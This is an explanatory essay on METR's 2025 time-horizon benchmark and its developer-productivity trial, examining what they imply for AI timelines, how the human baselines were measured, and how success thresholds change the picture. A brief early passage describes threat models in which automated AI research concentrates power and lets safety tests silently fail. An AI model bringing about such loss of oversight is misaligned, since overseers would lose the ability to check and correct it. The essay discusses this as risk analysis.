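# METR's task-horizon and developer-productivity findings as evidence for short or long AI timelines

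## The two findings and why they seemed to conflict

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do. In March 2025, it reported that AI systems were completing increasingly long programming tasks and that, if the trend continued, they would be able to complete month-long projects before the end of the decade. In July, it reported that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. People who expect AI to take over AI research within a few years cited the March result, while people who think AI is overhyped cited the July one.

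### METR and the automation of AI research

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022. METR describes its purpose as understanding whether AI developers are on track to lose control of the systems they build. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Those companies let it use their models for free, but it accepts no funding from them and relies mainly on donations.

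METR measures AI capabilities ranging from suggesting small code edits to doing AI research without human help, and it worries most about the research end. David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote both 2025 studies, explained why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). AI progress has several inputs: computing power, data, money and skilled labour. If AI systems could supply the labour, progress would become very rapid in some economic models, because each generation of systems would help build the next. Rein fears that one organisation could gain a great deal of power this way, and that safety tests could stop working before anyone noticed. The main reason for doubt, he said, is that labour may depend so heavily on computing power and data that even a vast supply of AI researchers would be held up waiting for computers to run their experiments.

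"AI timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach a chosen level of ability. For example, someone who gives even odds that AI will do most AI research by 2029 has short timelines, while a date of 2050 would make them long. Automated AI research matters more than most milestones because reaching it might bring all the later ones forward.

How far forward is disputed. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting generally. They were asked how likely it was that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up. The median answer was 20% among specialists and 8% among superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI already outperformed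 human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed their forecasts little, since many in both groups already expected it by 2027. A sample of 18 people provides only weak evidence, but the results help explain why so much of the argument is about month-long work.

### The two results

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act over many steps. A coding agent, for example, can open a file, run the program, read the error message and try again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix bugs in real open-source projects, and automated tests check the fixes.

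In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 170 software and research tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They measured each model's 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. Among the best models, this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3 model in the updated version of the paper. The 110 minutes is how long a person would need, and agents that succeed usually finish much sooner.

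The July study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), was a randomized trial. Sixteen developers chose real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

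Each estimate has a confidence interval, a range that indicates how much the number might vary by chance from sample to sample. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval for the slowdown has one end close to zero. METR (2025) pointed this out in an essay on how it had presented the trial. It considered the finding that people misjudge their own speed-up more robust than the slowdown.

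Neither interval covers external validity, which is how far a result holds outside the tasks, people and tools in the study. A slowdown among people who have spent years on a million-line project may not hold for someone writing a small app from scratch. Most of the argument over the two studies is about external validity rather than the arithmetic.

### Two quick inferences

The argument for short timelines extrapolates the growth in AI task horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 and a leading model when the March study appeared, had a horizon of about one hour. A working month is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings longer. At 207 days per doubling, that takes a little over four years, so a model with a one-month horizon should appear in the first half of 2029. Kwa and colleagues, fitting all their models together, got a central estimate of mid-2029. METR noted in its announcement,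 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that even a tenfold error in the absolute horizons would move the date by only about two years.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip's explainer for policymakers, connects month-long software tasks to automated research. It argues that software engineering is a major part of AI research and development, so a chart of software tasks is a leading indicator for AI progress as a whole. Others used the trend to estimate when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. After METR revised its estimates in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* said the faster recent growth suggested a median of three years until AGI.

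The opposite argument starts from how surprising the July result was. AI models had scored impressively on benchmarks, and the economists and machine-learning experts whom Becker and colleagues consulted predicted that the tools would save nearly 40% of the developers' time. Instead, the developers took longer with the tools. The argument is that if systems that do so well on benchmarks cannot speed up a professional at work, then benchmark gains are not improving real work, and rising scores are poor evidence that any work will soon be automated. Fortune similarly reported the trial as a contradiction of "lofty promises" about AI's effect on the economy. Becker and colleagues partly support the inference, since they took the slowdown as some evidence that AI may be less capable in practice than common benchmarks suggest.

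### What each inference assumes

The extrapolation to automated research works only if the benchmark tasks resemble research. According to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, METR meant the tasks to indicate the kinds of work with which agents could assist AI research. But only seven of the 170 are full machine-learning research-engineering problems, and even those have a defined goal and an automatic score. Researchers also have to decide which question deserves a month of computing time and work with colleagues whose plans change. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that realistic tasks rarely have automatic scoring and often involve other agents, limited resources and a high demand for reliability. Witkin went much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers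 of knowledge workers.

That seems too strong for AI research, much of which is programming. The resemblance is closest for the engineering and weakest for choosing what to engineer. Even if the resemblance were perfect, a horizon would not measure speed. METR (2026) pointed out that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Estimating a research speed-up from horizons would require measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing the rest themselves.

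The sceptical inference assumes that the effect of early-2025 tools in one setting predicts the effect of later tools in other settings. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising their results to other settings or to later tools. Their developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. They thought their results were consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also wrote that future models might well speed up the same developers on the same projects.

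The half about tools has held up less well over time. By METR's measure, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the March paper. METR also began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 but judged the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026). The half about setting is harder to dismiss. Engineers at an AI company also work in large codebases that they know well, so in this respect the trial may resemble their work more closely than a set of self-contained tasks does. But they also write a lot of short experimental code, where five years of familiarity matters less.

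### Why both results can be true

The studies measured different quantities, and they differed in nearly every part of the set-up.

| | March 2025: time horizon | July 2025: productivity trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the work | An AI agent alone | A developer, with AI as an optional assistant |
| Tasks | 170 self-contained tasks | 246 tasks from the developer's own project |
| Human comparison | Skilled professionals new to the task | The same developers without AI |
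| Standard for the work | An automatic score | The project's own review |
| Result | Length of task with a 50% chance of success | Change in working time |
| Period | Models from 2019 to 2025 | Tools from February to June 2025 |

An agent can improve quickly while its user still loses time. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to do a task alone. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 30 minutes, and if the agent fails, the developer starts from scratch. With a 10% success rate, the average time is 30 + 0.9 × 60 = 84 minutes. At 40% the average falls to 66 minutes, which is still slower than working alone, and at 70% it falls to 48 minutes, which is faster. A trial run at the 40% stage would therefore find a slowdown even though the agent was improving quickly. Real failures are less clean, since a developer can rescue part of a bad attempt or lose extra time trying to.

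Becker (2025), a lead author on the trial, has suggested that the bar may be much higher than this. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk comparing the two studies, he guessed that developers might need 95% to 99% correctness before they could accept an AI's suggestions without long checks, though he did not measure that threshold. He added that success rates leave out the time a person needs to work out what an AI did in the first part of a job before doing the second, and that doing both parts alone may be quicker.

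The conflict is more than a misunderstanding because the same model appears on both sides. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its one-hour horizon, was one of the two main models that the developers used, and many of their tasks took about an hour. METR's *Research Update* (2025) raised this puzzle. Part of the answer could be that the two studies measure task length by different people's working speeds. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, an hour's work for one of the trial's developers would count as 5 to 18 hours on the horizon scale, far beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon. But the *Research Update* gives a reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. On 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects, which had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, an agent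 using the model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, roughly what its horizon would suggest. METR preferred the explanation that passing tests is a lower standard than producing code a project would accept.

In its essay on presenting the trial, METR called the slowdown "to some extent" in tension with its horizon work. Rein, in the AXRP interview, thought the two results probably conflicted less than they seemed to. But the trial had made him less confident in using a horizon of about a week, or 40 working hours, as a rough marker for when AI might start to speed up AI research considerably. He thought people's ability to specify tasks clearly might turn out to be the bottleneck, and that automatic scoring might have made the models look more capable than they were.

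## The task-horizon measurement of March 2025

A typical AI benchmark is informative for only a few years, because weak models score close to zero on it and strong ones close to 100%. A test that separates the models of 2025 therefore cannot rank those of 2019. Kwa and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring models against the time each task takes a person. That put GPT-2 and o3 on one scale, but it also made the result depend on how well METR had timed the people.

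### The tasks

The 170 tasks came from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 of them, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. HCAST tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours. One of the quickest is looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A 56-minute task is writing a Python script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from example files. An eight-hour task is writing custom code for a graphics chip so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster.

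The seven research-engineering problems came from RE-Bench, and each is rated at eight hours. In one, the table a language model uses to turn words into numbers has been scrambled, and the task is to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

The other 66 tasks are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote these for the paper, before running any models on them, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail nearly all longer tasks. They included the older models because the trend was unstable when estimated from recent models alone. On HCAST and RE-Bench, the time horizon doubled about every six months across models from 2023 onwards, but about every three months across models from 2024 alone.

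Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so the suite has few tasks in between, where a model like GPT-3.5 would have its horizon. Automatic scoring also excludes work that takes judgement to assess, and by METR's own ratings even the messiest tasks are less messy than writing a good research paper.

### Timing the people

METR hired professionals, whom it calls baseliners, with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks, using a web app that stopped the clock when they answered, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, too much for timing a two-second task. The paper draws on more than 800 human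 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

The human time for an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives very slow attempts less weight, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted the models' performance better. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that ordinary averages would have made the times about 25% longer.

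On RE-Bench, by contrast, every person had eight hours, and METR set the AI's pass mark at the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours.

People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and failed attempts did not count towards the times. Kwa and colleagues left them out because many failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruptions or a contractor with the wrong background. For 21 HCAST tasks they had no usable human time, so METR's researchers estimated one.

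METR also calculated a horizon for the human baseliners, as if they were a model. The result was about 1.5 hours, even though METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. METR considered this artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to abandon hard tasks early. But it shows how weak the human data are for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

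### From success rates to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues then ran 12 leading models, plus four that were close behind, about eight times on each task. Software around each model let it run Python code and shell commands. The researchers scored each run as a pass or a fail. GPT-2 could not work with this software, so they assumed it would fail every HCAST and RE-Bench task. This assumption seems safe, since the much more capable GPT-3 failed all of them.

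For each model, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted separately to each model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of length has a predicted success rate of 65% on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates, and the 80% horizons in the paper are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

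HCAST includes families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, to keep large families from dominating the fit.

A 50% success rate could mean that a model solves half of the tasks every time, or that it solves every task half of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, describes a case in between for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew that a task was in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for it much more than a 50% success rate suggests.

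### The trend from GPT-2 to o3

Finally, METR plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The table shows some of the points. The figures up to o1-preview are METR's, as reproduced in *AI Doubling Rate*. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR tested the closest models still available.

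| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |

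Between the first and last rows, the horizon grew from 2.4 seconds to 110 minutes in a little over six years. That is a factor of 2,750, or 11.4 doublings, at about 197 days per doubling, close to the headline result of 207 days from the fitted curve. An exponential curve explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizons. Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but both fitted badly.

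The method does not force the horizons to grow exponentially. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the horizon calculation does not use release dates. The two Berkeley statisticians propose a different way of estimating horizons but do not dispute the exponential growth.

Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. The agent kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but in only 2 of 32 failures by OpenAI's o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, though o1's failures were also on harder tasks.

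Growth looked faster towards the end of the period. Without the SWAA tasks, the task horizon of models from 2023 to 2025 doubled every 172 days, which is within the margin of error of the long-run figure. On the full suite, the horizon of models from 2024 doubled every 143 days. o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But there were only seven leading models in 2024 and 2025, and Kwa and colleagues said they could not tell whether the change in slope was noise. Later models made noise a less likely explanation, since the sixfold growth in the nine months after the paper is a doubling every three and a half months.

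Kwa and colleagues thought the speed-up, if real, could have come from training models by trial and error to take many actions in sequence. They tentatively expected this training to keep growth above the 2019–2024 rate, but noted that the gain could be one-time, in which case growth would slow again once the easy improvements ran out.

### The extrapolation to month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as the target for their extrapolation partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. The 80% interval around their mid-2029 estimate starts in mid-2028, but the paper gives its end as mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2030 in the discussion. Mid-2030 fits better with their statement that the interval is about two years wide. If the 2024–2025 pace continued,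 there would be about a 50% chance of AI reaching the one-month horizon in late 2026 or 2027.

The interval is narrower than anyone's uncertainty should be. To get it, Kwa and colleagues repeatedly varied the mix of tasks, runs and models, some of their analysis choices and the human times, and recorded how far the date moved. This method leaves out external validity and any future change in the trend, which they wrote account for most of their uncertainty. The date also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's enlarged 2026 dataset, four reasonable growth curves fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

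METR has since used longer tasks and other kinds of measurement, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But the 2025 measurement still supplies the only measured points before 2023, and those points depend on the human completion times used in 2025.

### How good are the human times?

Witkin bases much of his case against the benchmark on its measurements of how long humans took to complete the tasks. He first objects that the sample was too small, with about three successful attempts per HCAST task by his count, many of them by the same people. Nguyen and Fithian similarly report that tasks in the enlarged suite typically had about four attempts each.

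Three attempts are few for estimating the length of one task, but the horizon depends on many tasks. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length. At that spread, the geometric mean of three attempts will usually be within a factor of 1.6. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out across a hundred tasks. Witkin's other objections are about errors that all point in the same direction, which do not cancel.

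METR recruited baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin is right that this sample is weak evidence about "humans", a word METR used freely in announcing the result. For automated AI research, though, the relevant comparison is with engineers at AI companies, and METR's contacts are probably closer to them than a random sample of programmers. Kwa concedes in a note that top engineers, such as those at the labs, would be faster than the baseliners. Horizons measured by lab engineers' completion times would therefore be shorter than the published ones.

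Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person also got their full hourly rate times that average. Witkin argues that most baseliners would earn more by working slowly, since only one could win the speed bonus.

Someone paid $75 an hour for a task that takes two hours on average could win a speed bonus of $150. With a one-in-three chance of winning, that bonus is worth about $50, while dragging the task out for another hour earns $75. This supports Witkin only if the person has no other task to move on to, because the next task would pay the same rate and have its own bonuses. Kwa and colleagues instead describe a temptation to guess quickly or give up and move on to something more profitable. Hourly pay may well have lengthened some of the times, but neither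 side has measured by how much.

The most damaging evidence in Witkin's article comes from METR's own paper. On four real issues from one repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code. The maintainers took 5, 20, 5 and 5 minutes, and the contractors took 81, 113, 69 and 93. Witkin concludes that the benchmark's human times are almost certainly inflated, and that the models' horizons are therefore inflated too.

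METR partly agrees. It writes on its page about current horizons that the human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the baseliners know much less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The models' results on the repository issues fit this reading, since they were roughly what the contractors' times would predict and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue involved writing simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes, but the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts.

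But dividing every horizon by 5 or 18 would be a mistake. METR designed the benchmark tasks to need little background knowledge, while the repository issues needed a lot, and one contractor had to ask what the project's data-management tool was. The differences in minutes also vary less than the ratios. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning an unfamiliar codebase than general slowness. If that amount stayed the same for longer work, a job that takes a maintainer four hours would take a newcomer about five and a quarter hours, or 1.3 times as long. Four issues are too few to establish this, and METR has no contractor time for the one long issue in the set, which took a maintainer nearly four hours.

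Witkin's last objection is that models may have seen solutions to some of the tasks in training, and remembering them would inflate the models' measured horizons. About a third of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 suite. Of those, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions.

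METR's March 2026 note partly tests this. For most models, dropping the tasks whose solutions METR knew were publicly listed changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The results are reassuring about the trend up to o3, but METR counted only 28 public HCAST tasks, compared with Witkin's figure of 64 for the full collection, so the test may have missed some of the tasks that worry him.

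### Would bad human times change the doubling time?

Many people answered Witkin by saying that the level of the horizons hardly matters. If every human time is three times too long, every horizon is too, and the line on a logarithmic chart is higher but has the same slope. Kwa and colleagues illustrated the difference with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Halving that horizon would delay the date when horizons reach one month by 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

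Kwa took the same view in a 2026 note. He gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he thought it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. But he stood by the long-run slope and the rough date for month-long tasks, which he considered the most important numbers in the paper.

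Witkin replies that the errors are probably not constant. An expert can't do a very short task much faster than other people can, but might finish a supposedly long one in far less time. If so, the newest models' horizons are the most exaggerated, and true growth is slower than the chart shows.

Errors of this kind appeared when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where the human times are annotators' guesses. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the guesses were responsible and had baseliners do four tasks that annotators had put at under 15 minutes. Those tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two longer tasks took about as long as the annotators had guessed. Underestimating the times for easy tasks had made the weaker models look worse, and so made progress look faster.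 In a comment on his article in Transformer, Witkin argued that other benchmarks cannot confirm METR's trend because many of them rely on guessed times like these. His objection is reasonable for SWE-bench Verified, at least.

The size of the problem can be roughly bounded. Suppose METR's times are correct for one-minute tasks and too long by a factor of 5 for eight-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. The 480-fold range between those lengths becomes a 96-fold range, and the doubling time rises from 207 days to about 280. Starting from o3, the projected date for a one-month horizon moves from the end of 2028 to 2031. With a factor of 18, the top of the range from METR's repository, the doubling time is about 390 days and the date is 2035. These assumptions are deliberately harsh, and growth is still exponential under them. But a move from 2028 to 2035 is the difference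 between short timelines and fairly long ones, so saying that the errors cancel is not an adequate answer to the objection.

Some evidence points against the errors growing with task length. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the times for short tasks most, so correcting for it would make recent growth steeper. Leaving out failed attempts also biases the times downward, especially on long tasks, where failure is common. Kwa and colleagues thought their longest times might be underestimates for this reason.

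METR's March 2026 note gives a reason to expect the opposite. In any noisy set of measurements, the largest values tend to be exaggerated, so most of the longest tasks probably take less time than recorded. METR estimated that this could considerably inflate the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, but found no substantial effect on models before Opus 4.5, including every model in the 2025 paper.

Human time may not measure difficulty for an AI equally well at all task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for the models. They estimate that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which might account for some of the apparent speed-up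 in 2024. The time people spent reading instructions could partly explain why difficulty varied so little in this range, since it would make easy tasks look longer than they are.

Kwa argues in the note that even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the tasks span a range of roughly 10,000 to one. This is reasonable for the trend since 2019. A fivefold error spread over that whole range would lengthen the doubling time from 207 days to about 250. The argument is weaker for recent growth, which depends on the long tasks alone. Kwa also cites a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that the times for most of the longer tasks are not based on human attempts, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The problem remained in the enlarged suite of January 2026, for which METR (2026) had measured human times on only 5 of the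 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The most direct test so far is *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in late November. Witkin had objected that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about those times through the whole calculation, including uncertainty from the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks with only an estimated time. This made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

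This is good evidence that the slope is robust to the kinds of error found in the published data. It also supports the critics' doubts about the absolute horizon lengths, because a model with a stated horizon of two hours could have an actual horizon of less than one hour or more than four.

METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might change the doubling time and that ErnestScribbler could not test. Kwa and colleagues did try to match baseliners to suitable tasks. If the best people did the long tasks, the people who did the easy tasks would have needed more than the recorded times to do the long ones, and horizons have grown faster than METR reported. If people worked outside their speciality on long tasks, as Witkin worries, the effect would be the opposite. Telling which is right requires data on how skilled the people on each task were, which ErnestScribbler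 has requested from METR.

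## What the choice of success threshold changes

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, a model's horizon would still depend on the required success rate. METR first estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. tdko took the 25-minute estimate as strong evidence against a prominent forecast of very fast progress.

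The threshold has had little effect on the measured growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for 80% horizons and 207 days for 50% horizons. As long as the two grow at the same rate, a stricter threshold only delays every projected date by a fixed amount. An 80% horizon that is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon is 2 to 2.6 doublings behind, or about 14 to 18 months at that pace. Nobody has measured what happens at 99%.

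### Why METR headlines 50%

The 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate because a model's successes and failures are most evenly mixed there. Estimates at high thresholds depend on rare failures. Suppose an agent attempts 20 different tasks of the same length, once each. An agent that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of a perfect score, and one that fails 3% of the time has a 54% chance, so a perfect score does little to distinguish them.

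METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. TH1.1, the enlarged suite of January 2026, has 228 tasks in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

The 80% horizon has problems too. Thomas Kwa called it "kind of an afterthought" in the same note. It comes from the same two-parameter logistic curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent measurement. A model that gets better only at tasks it rarely solves can get a lower 80% horizon, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes.

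Critics reply that the best-measured threshold may not be the useful one. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives reliability as one reason why models with a one-hour horizon have not automated most one-hour tasks. Hamilton (2026), who reanalysed METR's data, points out that some critical systems have to work 99.999% of the time. METR partly agrees, saying that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

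### When an even chance is enough

A 50% success rate can be enough if the result is easy to check and a failed attempt does little harm. Speeding up a program is an example, since running it shows whether the agent succeeded. If attempts were independent, five tries would give a 97% chance of at least one success, and seven would give 99%.

But attempts at the same task are far from independent. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it solved each of the remaining tasks half of the time, one attempt per task would solve 50% of all the tasks and two attempts would solve 58%. More attempts would never raise the total above 67%.

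The same pattern helps someone who can't check the results but can recognise the tasks that GPT-5 always solves. Such consistency is common in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if each run were an independent draw at the predicted success rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a related finding by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that requiring four successes in a row shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.4 on average. If runs were independent, the factor would be nearly eight for a curve like GPT-5's.

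A 50% horizon understates how far a user can rely on an agent for familiar kinds of work, and overstates what retries can achieve. In AI research, retries should help most with engineering that has a measurable goal. They help less with interpreting an ambiguous experiment, where checking the answer may take as long as producing it.

### GPT-5 at 80% and 99%

Estimating a 99% horizon from the other two requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposes the simplest one, that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This would make sense if a task were a chain of steps that all had to succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work and a 50% chance of doing Tuesday's would have a 25% chance of doing both.

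On this model the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. GPT-5's chance of success halves with every 137 minutes of task length:

P(success) = 2^(−t/137)

This gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 99% horizon of 2 minutes.

METR's logistic curve has a slope as well, so it can match both published figures. The horizon at success rate p is

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. At 80%, the ratio (1 − p)/p is one quarter. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.48 times its 80% horizon, so 4^(1/β) = 5.48 and 1/β is about 1.23. At 99% the ratio is 1/99, and the horizon is 137 minutes divided by 99^1.23, or about 29 seconds.

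Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which extends the constant-rate model by letting the failure rate rise or fall with task length. A Weibull curve through GPT-5's two published points gives a 99% horizon of 14 seconds. The last column of the table compares the three curves on tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a nine-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
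| Constant failure rate | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 6% |
| Logistic | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 24% |
| Weibull | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 17% |

The mismatch between 44 and 25 minutes suggests that GPT-5's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer than it would with a constant failure rate. If so, GPT-5 is less reliable on short tasks and more successful on long ones than its half-life implies.

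This evidence is weak for GPT-5 alone. Until March 2026, METR's fitting method included a mistaken penalty that made the curves too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Zhao fitted the 2025 suite separately and got a slope for GPT-5 that makes its 50% horizon only 3.5 times its 80% horizon, compared with the 3.1 times that the constant-rate model predicts. Hamilton's finding of the same gradual decline in every model tested is stronger evidence.

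The 99% horizon is much less certain. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven others, but the two curves diverge at high reliability. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the fitted Weibull curves give 99% horizons one-twentieth as long as the logistic ones. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve but considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

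Because horizons grow exponentially, large differences in horizon length translate into smaller differences in dates. With curves fitted to GPT-5 and a doubling time of 207 days, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 3.5 years after the 50% horizon on the constant-rate model, 4.6 years after on the logistic curve and 5.2 years after on the Weibull. At the faster pace of 2025, a doubling every three and a half months, the delay is between 1.8 and 2.7 years. Requiring 99% success would therefore rule out some short timelines but wouldn't delay automation by decades. This assumes that 99% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons. METR expects a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been so close, but it can't check this with its current tasks.

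### Why success falls with task length

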